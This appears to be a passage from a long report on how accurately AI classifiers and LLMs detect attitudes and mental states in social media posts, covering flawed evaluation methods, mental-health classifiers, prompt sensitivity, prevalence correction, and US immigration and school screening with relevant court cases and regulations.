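To work out how many flags are right, we need the software's recall and false-positive rate, which usually come from the developer's own tests. In most tests, the developer collects posts, pays several people to label each one, and treats the majority's label as correct. The developer then trains the software on most of the posts, runs it on the rest (the held-out posts) and reports an F1 score.

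Suppose a company builds a detector for posts that approve of arson. It searches one forum for words like "burn" and "torch", has three students label the results, drops the posts they find too unclear, and keeps 1,000 that approve of arson and 1,000 that don't. The detector finds 92 per cent of the approving posts in the held-out set and wrongly flags 8 per cent of the others, so its F1 score is 0.92. That score would mislead a buyer even if the company published it in good faith.

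The students labelled posts written by other people. If all three misread "torch the lot", which its author wrote about a pile of old timetables, the detector is scored as correct when it makes the same mistake.

A majority vote also makes a doubtful post look as certain as a clear one, because a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote of three produce the same label. Nakamura and colleagues found that models do worst on texts that human readers disagree about, so dropping the unclear posts raises the score.

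The 92 per cent recall covers only posts that contain one of the company's search words. "That place had it coming" contains none of them, so it was left out of the test, and missing it doesn't lower the detector's score. Tests of party classifiers on strong partisans, who are the easiest people to classify, have a similar flaw.

Half the test posts approve of arson, a share unlikely in any forum a customer wants to screen. If one post in 100 approves, the detector's F1 falls to 0.19.

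The held-out posts also come from the same forum and the same few weeks as the training posts. If the regulars there call the burnt depot "the shed", the detector may learn to associate "shed" with approval. This will raise its score on the held-out posts, but on another forum it may flag posts about garden sheds.

A further problem with LLMs is that a model may have seen a public test set during training. *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), calls this training leakage. An earlier version reported that GPT-4o appeared to have memorised the exact text of many financial headlines and US congressional bills. One remedy is to test a model only on posts written after its training data ended.

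### Classifiers that failed on patients

Developers often rely on convenient labels because good ones are hard to get. Researchers trying to detect mental illness from social media, for example, seldom had access to people with a diagnosis, so they looked for online behaviour that seemed to indicate one. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three of these substitutes for a schizophrenia diagnosis.

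The first group was 861 Twitter users who followed the account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia. The second was 412 users who had written that they had a schizophrenia diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read such statements along with the ten tweets before and after each one, and the researchers kept the 153 users whose statements seemed genuine. They matched each group with ordinary users who had not mentioned schizophrenia, and trained a classifier on each set, using common phrases and categories of words.

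The researchers then studied people whose condition they knew, using Facebook or Twitter archives shared by 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 healthy volunteers. They trained a fourth classifier on most of these people and kept back 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers to test all four classifiers. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it (0.5 is guessing).

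| Classifier trained on | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the 29 people | Patients it recognised (of 20) | Healthy people it flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| People who reported a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Reports that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

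The classifier with the best score on its own data did worst on the patients. Its data came from followers of a support organisation, who include carers, clinicians and campaigners, and it had learned how people write when they discuss mental health openly. It flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill". It missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing was more common in its comparison group. The third classifier missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies.

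With only 29 people in the test, scores of 0.38 and 0.51 are both compatible with guessing. Some of the fall may also come from the change of platform, since 99 per cent of the patients' and volunteers' posts were from Facebook, and the patients' accounts were mostly private. The researchers found that the language on the two platforms was similar overall, but that is a coarse check. The fourth classifier had the advantage of being tested on people from the same study as its training data, so its score of 0.82 doesn't show that it would work at another hospital.

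A current LLM would probably recognise the joke about day mode. But if its developer tested it on followers of a support account, a high score would still only show that it could recognise followers. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), which looks back at this work, explains this by saying that the field relied too much on behavioural substitutes and cared too much about scale. A systematic review, *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, found a similar pattern. Most of the studies it covered reported good to excellent results without clinical diagnoses, and the two that had diagnoses reported the most cautious results.

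### What published research checks

Social scientists now use LLMs to label text for many of the same constructs, and journals make them describe their methods, so their papers show what careful users check. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. It found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept, covering 50 separate measurement tasks.

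In 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one prompt, they asked only whether a post was "offensive". Only four tasks had a prompt with a detailed definition of what to include and exclude. For eight tasks, researchers reported no validation. Of the other 42, 28 had only one kind of evidence, usually a comparison with labels that the researchers treated as correct.

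The comparisons varied in quality. In 16 tasks, researchers compared the LLM with another computer method. When that method was an off-the-shelf tool, they mostly hadn't checked whether it worked on their own texts. Some researchers did not report how well their human readers agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. In one paper, researchers checked 50 of 68,000 posts. If 1 per cent of the 68,000 had the property being measured, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 60 per cent of the time.

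Desai and colleagues also looked at what researchers did when a model would not answer. One team discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the request until it got a number. Two papers gave reasons to think that refusals were harmless in their data. Refusals might not be harmless when testing a detector of violent posts, because the model could refuse to label the most violent ones, and discarding those would improve its score.

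These papers are early uses of a new method, and Desai and colleagues hope that norms will improve. A broader search suggests that improvement is still needed. In the literature review for *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), 85 of 93 papers on labelling text recommended using LLMs at least under certain conditions, and 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model.

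### When the prompt or the model changes

A test score applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues found in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) that small changes to a prompt could greatly change how many texts got each label. They studied toxicity, sentiment, stance towards rumours and the framing of news, using ChatGPT and two other models that are now old. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that prompts with the same meaning still produce different labels, especially on tasks that need interpretation. Taking a majority vote over several prompts reduces the problem but does not remove it.

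Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts for each model. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's later share returns. The size of the relationship, its statistical significance and sometimes its direction depended on the model and prompt.

Baumann and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 18 models and 37 labelling tasks from published studies. They checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as the original labels on 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 per cent of cases, and those from small models in half. The rate was as low as 5 per cent for detecting humour but over 65 per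 cent for ideology with some models and prompts.

More accurate models made fewer of these mistakes, but even very accurate ones made some. Features of the prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in risk that the researchers could explain. This is compatible with the evidence that wording matters if changing the wording moves the results without making them reliably better or worse.

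This gives people a lot of freedom to get the answer they want. By choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where the original labels showed none. An agency that wanted to show rising hostility towards it could try several prompts and publish the result that supported its claim.

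Labelling more posts does not correct a model's systematic errors. If a prompt makes a model read complaints as threats, the model will do so in a million posts as in a thousand, while the reported margin of error shrinks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) showed this with people's votes on chatbot answers. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so less often as the data grew, because they did not account for the choice of model and prompt. Intervals that did account for it still contained the true value 95 per cent of the time.

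*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change their cloud models without telling anyone, and recommends recording the model version and the exact prompt. A buyer should therefore ask for a new test whenever the version or the prompt changes. Running several prompt wordings on the same posts is also worthwhile. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises revisiting the definition of what is being labelled when models keep disagreeing.

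### Asking for more than agreement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that computer scientists should test their measures the way social scientists do. They separate four levels: the loose idea people have in mind, an explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. Developers often go from the loose idea to the instrument without writing an explicit definition.

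Their paper is about measuring what AI systems do, such as how often a chatbot demeans a social group, but the method also suits software that reads posts. The table applies the paper's seven kinds of evidence to the arson detector.

| Kind of evidence | A check on the arson detector |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the flagged posts look like approval to a moderator and to a regular on the forum? |
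| Content validity | Does it catch the main ways people approve of a fire, including "had it coming"? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trained readers who apply the same definition? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it ignore furious posts about bus fares that condemn the fire? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it find more approval on a forum that celebrates arson than on one for model buses? |
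| Predictive validity | Are the authors it flags likelier than others to give money to the arsonists' defence fund? |
| Consequential validity | Do drivers stop complaining about their shifts online once they know about it? |

The usual F1 test measures only agreement with readers, which Wallach and colleagues call "a single, very narrow definition of validity". Like Messick, they want developers to recheck validity for each new use, and they ask for a higher standard when the stakes are high. They admit that nobody can say exactly how much evidence is enough. A company could therefore report all seven checks, do badly on two and still describe its detector as validated, unless the buyer has set the pass marks in advance.

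In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues developed a simple way to check content validity. They point out that no psychologist would publish a questionnaire after testing only whether it matched other people's ratings, although researchers do this with text software. They trained and tested several kinds of model to recognise problems such as bullying, self-harm and eating disorders, using Reddit posts and conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service that lets people in distress text a volunteer counsellor. They then gave the models phrases that clinicians considered obvious signs of each problem and counted how many the models caught.

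Some models with good ordinary scores missed obvious phrases. A classifier based on a widely used psychological word list reached an average AUC of 0.82 on the crisis conversations but caught only 77 per cent of the phrases, and only 40 per cent for the problem on which it did worst. An eating-disorder classifier can score well without recognising "anorexia" if the word is rare in its test posts. GPT-4o, which the researchers tried only on the Reddit posts, had an AUC of 0.91 and caught 94 per cent of the phrases, so stronger models seem to miss far fewer of them.

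The check counts only the cases the software misses, so software that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The Reddit half of the study also treated the forum where someone posted as the correct label for the post, a mistake similar to the one made with the followers of the support account. A worried mother may post in a forum about addiction without being addicted herself.

In a second study, Low and colleagues predicted whether a crisis service would ask emergency services to intervene, rather than what label a reader would give. Their model scored conversations for signs of 49 known suicide risk factors. They trained it on equal numbers of the two outcomes but tested it on a more realistic mix, in which 206 of 2,358 conversations (9 per cent) led to an intervention. The model did about as well with the first three quarters of a conversation as with all of it, so it might alert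 a supervisor earlier.

Mentions of lethal means were the most informative feature for the model, followed by mentions of drugs and overdose. Active suicidal thoughts and plans ranked only eighteenth. Everyone in the test had expressed a wish to die, so more specific details separated the urgent cases. Similarly, words about weapons did little to separate terrorists' manifestos from posts on an extremist forum.

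This is a much harder test than separating suicidal people from people discussing football, but the comparison group had no plan, means or time in mind, and the study left out people in between, who are the hardest to judge. The model was also trained on the decisions of supervisors who could read the same conversations, so it learned to predict when staff would call for help, which may differ from when somebody was about to die. The researchers say that anyone who wants to use such a model should first weigh the benefits of intervening against the harms.

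They also suggest a stronger test for some mental states. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a task that relaxes them or one that makes them anxious, then ask them to write about how they feel. A valid measure of anxiety should give the second group higher scores. The researchers would know what caused the difference, so they wouldn't need anyone to judge the text. This test would work for mild anxiety, but nobody could ethically induce suicidal despair or a wish to attack a depot.

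### Why an average can be corrected when a single label cannot

An imperfect detector can still support a good estimate of how common something is. Suppose it flags 8 per cent of the posts on a forum as approving of arson. Its recall is 0.90, and its specificity, the share of other posts that it correctly leaves alone, is 0.95. If π is the true share of approving posts, then

0.08 = 0.90 × π + 0.05 × (1 − π)

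π = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.035

In 10,000 posts, the detector flags 800. About 318 of these flags (40 per cent) are correct and 482 are false alarms. It also misses 35 posts that approve of arson. About 3.5 per cent of the posts therefore approve of arson, less than half the 8 per cent that the detector flags.

If we know how many errors of each kind the detector made, we can correct the total by subtracting the 482 authors wrongly flagged from the 800 flagged and adding the 35 missed, which gives 353. We still can't correct the labels, because the error rates give every flagged author the same 40 per cent chance of having been flagged correctly.

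Ludwig and colleagues recommend a general version of this correction. The researcher reads a random sample of the texts, finds the model's average error in that sample, and subtracts it from the model's result. If someone reads 2,000 of the forum's posts and finds 96 false alarms and 7 misses, the average error is (96 − 7) / 2,000, or about 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the model's 8 percent again gives 3.5 percent.

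The method also works for comparisons if the researcher estimates error rates separately wherever they might differ. Suppose the detector also flags 8 per cent of posts on a second forum, where people use more fire slang and it wrongly flags 7 per cent of harmless posts instead of 5. The true share there is (0.08 − 0.07) / (0.90 − 0.07), or 1.2 per cent. Approval is therefore about three times as common on the first forum, although the detector flags the same share of posts on both. Using the first forum's error rates for both would hide this difference.

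Ludwig and colleagues call the combination of a model and a small hand-labelled sample a possible "free-lunch", because it can be more precise than the sample alone. But that depends on the model making few errors. With the 2,000 posts from the first forum, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, while counting the approving posts in the sample alone would give a margin of about 0.8. The detector makes the estimate less precise because its errors vary more from post to post than the hand labels do. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless posts, the margin would shrink to about 0.5.

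Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic about such corrections. In their tests, the standard methods reduced false discoveries to the expected level but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone often protected better against false discoveries than adding 100,000 LLM labels. Both teams still agree that nobody should trust the model's labels without a human sample.

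If readers labelled that sample, 3.5 per cent is the share of posts that readers would call approving. To estimate the share of authors who approve, the researcher would need answers from a random sample of those authors, which is possible when the topic is vaccines or bus fares.

Asking a random sample of authors about their intentions is a poor way to test a detector of planned attacks. If one author in 10,000 is planning an attack, a random sample of 2,000 has about an 82 per cent chance of containing none. Even if everyone in the sample told the truth, the researcher usually could not estimate the detector's recall.

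## What is known about systems in use

People usually learn how an agency screens their posts only when a journalist, an inspector or a court obtains the records. Journalists, inspectors and courts have given US immigration screening a lot of attention, so more is known about it than about most other systems.

The Department of Homeland Security ran pilots of social media screening in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 its Inspector General found that the department had not set measures of success for the pilots. Such measures need to cover the applicants the software passes as well as those it flags, and OpenAI's figures would need to do the same. Also in 2017, ICE planned the much more ambitious Extreme Vetting Initiative.

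### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025 the State Department began looking for foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, an effort officials called "Catch and Revoke". Senior officials told Axios that it included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. Officials were looking especially for signs of sympathy with terrorism after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. One official said that a post could be grounds for revoking a visa if it appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas".

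The officials did not tell Axios which model they used, how they had defined "pro-Hamas" for it, or how often it was right. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model scored every account for sympathy with Hamas, or that software only matched students' names to accounts and people then read the posts. Scoring errors would misrepresent what students had written, and matching errors would attribute strangers' posts to them.

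Posts were only part of the evidence. Officials planned to search government databases for visa holders who had been arrested but allowed to stay, and they were checking lawsuits brought by Jewish students and news reports of demonstrations. An arrest record can be wrong or unfair, but an official can check whether the arrest took place.

"Catch and Revoke" also refers to a cable that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent to more than 200 diplomatic posts on 28 February 2025. According to *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), a judgment in a case about the deportation of protesters, the cable told consular officers to use law enforcement systems to monitor visa holders, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. An updated cable in May reported that revocations were up 150 per cent on the same weeks of 2024. In March, Rubio had said that the administration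 might have revoked more than 300 student visas, according to Good Morning America.

These totals show how much officials did, but they are no evidence that officials chose the right people. Suppose the department reviewed the accounts of 50,000 students, 250 of whom had endorsed the attack. Software with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would flag 225 of the 250, along with about 2,488 other students. If officials then revoked 300 visas, most of the revocations could be correct or hardly any, depending on how well people reviewed the 2,713 flagged accounts.

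### How officials found the protesters

The most complete account of how people sorted through names comes from the lawsuit *AAUP v. Rubio*. The American Association of University Professors and other academic groups challenged a policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses over nine days in July 2025.

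Peter Hatch, who runs an ICE intelligence office with about 1,000 analysts, testified that his superiors told him to review the names on the website Canary Mission. The site lists more than 5,000 people and claims to document those who "promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews" on campuses. Hatch had not heard of it before March 2025. Some other names came from the website of the group Betar and from senior officials. Hatch moved analysts from units such as counterterrorism and cyber intelligence to a "Tiger Team" to get through the list quickly.

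In these cases, a private website did the flagging. Young made no finding on whether the site's contents were true. This evidence concerns the protesters and doesn't rule out that the State Department used AI to review other students' accounts.

The choice of list skewed who was investigated, much as badly chosen search words skew a test set. The list could include a student who had only criticised Israel and omit one who had praised the attack but had not come to the website's attention. Many of the people investigated would be critics of Israel, because the website had selected people partly for their opposition to Israel.

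The team wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the 5,000 people. Hatch's office normally writes a report on everyone it looks into, but this time there were so many names that it wrote reports only on people who had protested, and it was interested only in non-citizens. The 5 per cent therefore shows roughly what share of the list met those two conditions and had something on file that the analysts thought relevant. It does not measure the list's precision, because the analysts were not deciding who supported Hamas.

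Nobody had told the analysts what "supporting terrorist organizations" meant. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked Hatch, he said that analysts look for indicators and do not judge whether an activity really supports terrorism. His examples ranged from statements in favour of a terrorist leader to gifts of money. These cover at least two meanings of "sympathy", and one of them, giving money, is a crime.

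### From a file to a conclusion

ICE referred only some of the people in these reports to the State Department. The analysts wrote roughly 100 to 200 reports on protesters, and Andre Watson, a senior ICE official, recalled making fewer than 50 referrals. When he and his team thought a referral was appropriate, he signed a letter to the department. The table, based on Young's findings, compares the contents of three of the files with the conclusions in the letters.

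| Person | What the file contained | What the letter concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident | Charges including trespass after a protest at Barnard College, and posts linking her to a library occupation where protesters handed out Hamas flyers | Her activities might be "indicating support for a designated terrorist organization" |
| Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident | Articles and posts about his criticism of Israel and his part in protests at Columbia University | He was "involved in antisemitic activities", and deporting him fitted the president's orders |
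| Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University | Her Canary Mission profile, and an opinion article she had co-written that urged Tufts to sell investments linked to Israel | Her associations might be "indicating support for a designated terrorist organization" |

Young noted that there was no evidence that Chung herself had handed out flyers. The letter in Chung's case based its claim about what she supported on what other people did at a protest.

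In Öztürk's case, Stuart Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, checked the inference and noted in writing that ICE had provided no evidence that she had done anything antisemitic or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. He concluded that ICE's information "does not establish any potential ineligibility". But he pointed out that the department could still revoke her visa at its discretion, and recommended doing so. John Armstrong, the department's most senior consular official, approved the recommendation the same day, and agents arrested her four days later.

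Wilson understood the article correctly, and his superiors had his doubts in writing. But the law let them revoke a student visa without showing that the conclusion about its holder was true, so catching the mistake did not change the outcome, and better software would not have either.

Armstrong testified that he had considered the case carefully and had relied on Öztürk's actions and associations rather than her words. Young believed that these were his reasons but found that he had misunderstood the law, because the First Amendment also protects expressive actions. Armstrong also had a broad idea of support. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation whose lawyers represent the academics, he testified that a call to limit military aid to Israel could count against a visa holder.

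Officials at each stage also left the judgement to somebody else. The analysts collected indicators without deciding what they meant, and Watson signed letters that other people had written. In his memorandum on a fourth person, Badar Khan Suri, Rubio based his decision on the assessment by ICE and its parent department, "to which we defer". According to the Knight Institute, Watson testified that he had referred every report that reached him under the new programme. Those reports might all have been strong, although Öztürk's was one of them. If a reviewer approves every file, his approval gives the next official no new information.

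### What the courts have decided

On 30 September 2025 Young ruled that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had intentionally chilled the academics' freedom of speech. The Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* records that he set the policy aside in January 2026. He also ordered a measure to help members of the academic groups challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court put that order on hold. The government filed a brief in the appeal on 29 October 2026, and the court has not yet heard oral argument. In August 2026 a second federal judge, Noël Wise, found that policies of deporting foreign students over their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

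These rulings concern freedom of speech, so they would apply equally to a system that made no mistakes. Officials would still be punishing people for lawful opinions even if the model identified every critic of Israel correctly. A court can therefore strike down a policy without finding out how accurate its software was.

### The unions' lawsuit

The lawsuit that deals most directly with AI is *United Auto Workers v. Department of State*, which three labour unions filed in October 2025, represented by lawyers from the digital-rights group EFF. The unions claim that the government uses AI and other automated technology to monitor visa holders and permanent residents, and then punishes those whose views it dislikes (EFF, *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State*, 2025).

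So far these are allegations. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) states that Catch and Revoke includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of accounts, but its source for this is the Axios report. Both documents therefore rely on the same evidence, which is what unnamed officials told a journalist.

The unions also allege that the government's systems can process the online activity of all 55 million people who hold US visas. That may well be true, but it is a claim about capacity rather than use. A separate allegation, based on an NBC News report, is that a task force at the Department of Homeland Security has used such tools to search the posts of some 1.5 million foreign students.

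EFF (2026) announced that Judge Alvin Hellerstein had refused on 1 October 2026 to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true and decides whether their claims could succeed, so the ruling does not establish that the government used AI in this way. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the government may have to disclose how the reviews worked.

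After the unions sued, a State Department spokesperson publicly defended the visa policy. The spokesperson said the department would continue to revoke the visas of people who put the safety of Americans at risk, and accused those people of "anti-American, pro-terrorist, and antisemitic hate".

The unions allege that members have deleted accounts, made them private and stopped posting on subjects the government might dislike. If so, the screening has also weakened the evidence it relies on. An official who looks at an empty account cannot tell whether its owner supports Hamas, fears being misunderstood or has no interest in posting. People who know about the screening are the most likely to stop posting, and anyone planning an attack has a strong reason to find out about it.

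### Screening for "anti-American" views

Screeners now also look for more than support for terrorism. In June 2025 the State Department began requiring applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media accounts public so that consular officers could look for "hostile attitudes" (Duke Law, *US State Dept. Review of Social Media for Foreign Student Visa Applicants*). It had tried out stricter checks the previous month on people travelling to Harvard. In December it extended the checks to skilled workers applying for visas and their families. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides on green cards and work permits, announced in August 2025 that it would take "anti-Americanism" into account.

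Citing a New York Times report, the unions allege that training materials for green card officers gave examples of posts that should weigh heavily against an applicant. One showed a map with "Israel" crossed out and "Palestine" written in. Another read "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine".

Examples like these would probably make officers more consistent, since it is easier to compare a post with a sample than with an abstract noun. An LLM with the same examples in its prompt would probably flag posts like the second one very consistently too. But the examples don't make the label valid. The second post clearly condemns Israel's conduct. It mentions neither America nor Jews, so nothing in the text supports inferring hostility towards either.

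These instructions are for human officers, who could follow them without AI. If the agency added a model, it would need to test whether the model agreed with the officers and whether the officers' judgments measured anti-Americanism.

In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Unusually, it then published examples of what they had posted, so readers could judge whether it had understood the posts. But the deputy secretary of state had threatened to act against people who were "rationalizing" or "making light of" the killing, and those phrases cover people who explain a motive or make a tasteless joke without approving of murder. Readers also cannot tell from these examples how many similar posts the department read and decided to ignore.

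### Tools that agencies buy

Agencies buy many of their tools from private companies. In a document cited in the unions' complaint, ICE justified buying from a company called Penlink without inviting competing bids. ICE argued that although the posts and other data may already be online, Penlink's tools make it possible to find patterns and connect people in ways that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone".

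Speed is a reasonable argument for buying a search tool, because an analyst can check what the tool finds, such as a telephone number shared by two accounts. But speed is not evidence of accuracy, since a tool could be just as fast and still be wrong half the time.

The complaint also cites a 2023 report by 404 Media about Fivecast software that the Department of Homeland Security used to detect "sentiment and emotion". Tools that score emotion need a different kind of evidence, because an analyst cannot check an anger score the way she can check a telephone number. She can read the posts and decide whether they sound angry, but that only adds a second reader's opinion. A vendor's product might agree with a post's author more often than the LLMs that Li and colleagues tested, but a customer who sees only a demonstration cannot tell.

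Sentiment scores can also be accurate but irrelevant. ICE asked for a running count of negative references to itself, which would include, for example, a woman's complaint that the agency lost her husband's medication. Her post is negative, but it does not suggest that she is dangerous.

### The agencies' case

Officials make a serious argument that the amount of material justifies using AI. Hatch testified that a small number of analysts might have needed six months to get through the 5,000 names, and that his agency could not take that long. A senior State Department official told Axios that it would be "negligent" to ignore publicly available information when AI tools could help examine it. Most people would want a consular officer to know if an applicant had openly announced a plan to attack a synagogue.

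Armstrong told the court that if officials got such decisions wrong, the result could be another Boston Marathon bombing or 9/11. Young acknowledged the pressure officials work under. The argument has some mathematical basis, because if missing an attacker does far more harm than wrongly refusing a visa, it can be right to refuse someone who is probably harmless.

The harm a terrorist attack would do can justify acting on weak evidence only if that evidence raises the probability that the person is an attacker. Öztürk's article was evidence of her opinion about a university's investments, and such an opinion is not evidence that somebody is planning an attack.

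Secrecy has a legitimate purpose too, because people who know exactly which phrases a system looks for can avoid them. Hatch did not list all the indicators his analysts used and told the court that he didn't want to give more detail. An agency could keep its indicators secret and still publish numbers that would be of little use to a terrorist: how many people it flagged, how many of the flags its own investigators later confirmed, and how many problems they found in a random sample of people it had not flagged.

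Agencies also reply that people, not software, make the final decisions. That is true of the cases in *AAUP v. Rubio*, where the people involved were named and gave evidence. Whether this protects anyone depends on what those people read before they decide.

The law firm Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports on a case in which government officials terminated grants on the basis of ChatGPT's answers. The officials had asked ChatGPT to answer "Yes" or "No" about each grant, with an explanation of no more than 120 characters. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints, but the court rejected this. According to Sidley, the court found that the officials had not examined the grant applications, and that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" of any meaningful review of ChatGPT's reasons before they acted on them.

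The grant officials were judging institutions' projects, and no one's liberty was at stake. But 120 characters is shorter than many of the posts that agencies screen. An immigration officer who received only a "Yes" and one short sentence about a student's account would be in the same position, and the agency could still truthfully say that the officer made the final decision.

### School monitoring

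Unlike the immigration agencies, American schools have produced a count of alerts with a verdict on each. In 2025 the Associated Press investigated the use of Gaggle, which scans what pupils write on their school accounts, in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents over ten months, according to records the AP obtained from the school district. School officials decided that almost two thirds of them were nothing to worry about, including more than 200 from homework.

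So roughly one alert in three was worth a closer look. This precision is much higher than one would expect from software screening ordinary posts for rare threats, partly because Gaggle's staff check what the software finds before they alert a school. The system also looks for several kinds of trouble, and some, such as distress, are far more common among teenagers than plans for violence.

The officials' verdicts are better evidence than an annotator's labels, since somebody at the school can talk to the pupil. The verdicts can still be wrong, because a pupil may claim to be fine just to end the conversation. These records also don't show how many pupils in distress the software missed, so they can be used to estimate its precision but not its recall.

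Educators told the Associated Press that such software has saved lives. This is plausible but hard to prove, for the same reason that it is hard to know which of OpenAI's referrals to the police prevented an attack. About 400 alerts in Lawrence raised concerns that officials took seriously. If a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation with a counsellor, a school could reasonably accept two false alarms for every pupil the software helps.

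False alarms sometimes lead to arrests. The Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates and set off her school's monitoring software. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Her mother agreed that the joke was wrong, but said the rest of the conversation showed it was not a threat.

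## What evidence each kind of use should require

A school that wants to call the police about a pupil's joke needs much better evidence than one that wants to offer her a talk with a counsellor. Existing laws and professional standards contain parts of a rule that would require stronger evidence for more serious actions. Most of them require some proof that a system works, but they do not define what counts as working for a system meant to detect a state of mind.

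### What present rules demand

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others that it lists as high-risk. It includes emotion recognition in both groups, but only when a system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give call-centre software that infers a customer's anger from pitch and volume as an example of a high-risk system. The rules on emotion recognition do not apply if software infers the same anger from a complaint typed into a chat window.

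The European Commission is concerned about emotion recognition because of its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues judged facial expressions by the same three criteria, plus validity, and software that reads posts can fail them too. The EU AI Act therefore separates face-reading from text-reading by type of data, although the evidence for both has similar weaknesses.

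The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers intentions. So it is unclear whether a school may use a camera to infer that a pupil intends to hit somebody. Software that looks for distress in pupils' messages seems to fall outside the Act's high-risk list as well, because its education entries cover only admissions, marking, placement and cheating in tests.

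Systems that read posts for the police or a border agency count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that monitors posts and flags users for "potential extremist affiliation". Another flags individual travellers as risks, and it counts as high-risk even if the flag only leads to a further check. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The Act also bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but police may use software to support an assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

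Developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, declare the systems' accuracy, and use data that represent the people affected. They must also document their assumptions about what the data measure, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring construct validity. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and a developer could apparently satisfy it by reporting agreement with annotators. Systems that governments use exclusively for national security are exempt.

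None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes a heavy compliance burden partly to the late arrival of technical standards. Developers who follow those standards are presumed to comply with the law. Only one standard, on how companies manage quality, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

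The main rules for US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies must take precautions with "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when law enforcement uses it to monitor social media or when it is used to assess the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter or stay in the country.

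For these uses, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and document whether its data suit the purpose. Someone who did not develop the system must review this assessment. The agency must also monitor the system after deployment and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If a vendor will not give access to its model, the agency can send it test posts and examine the outputs. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

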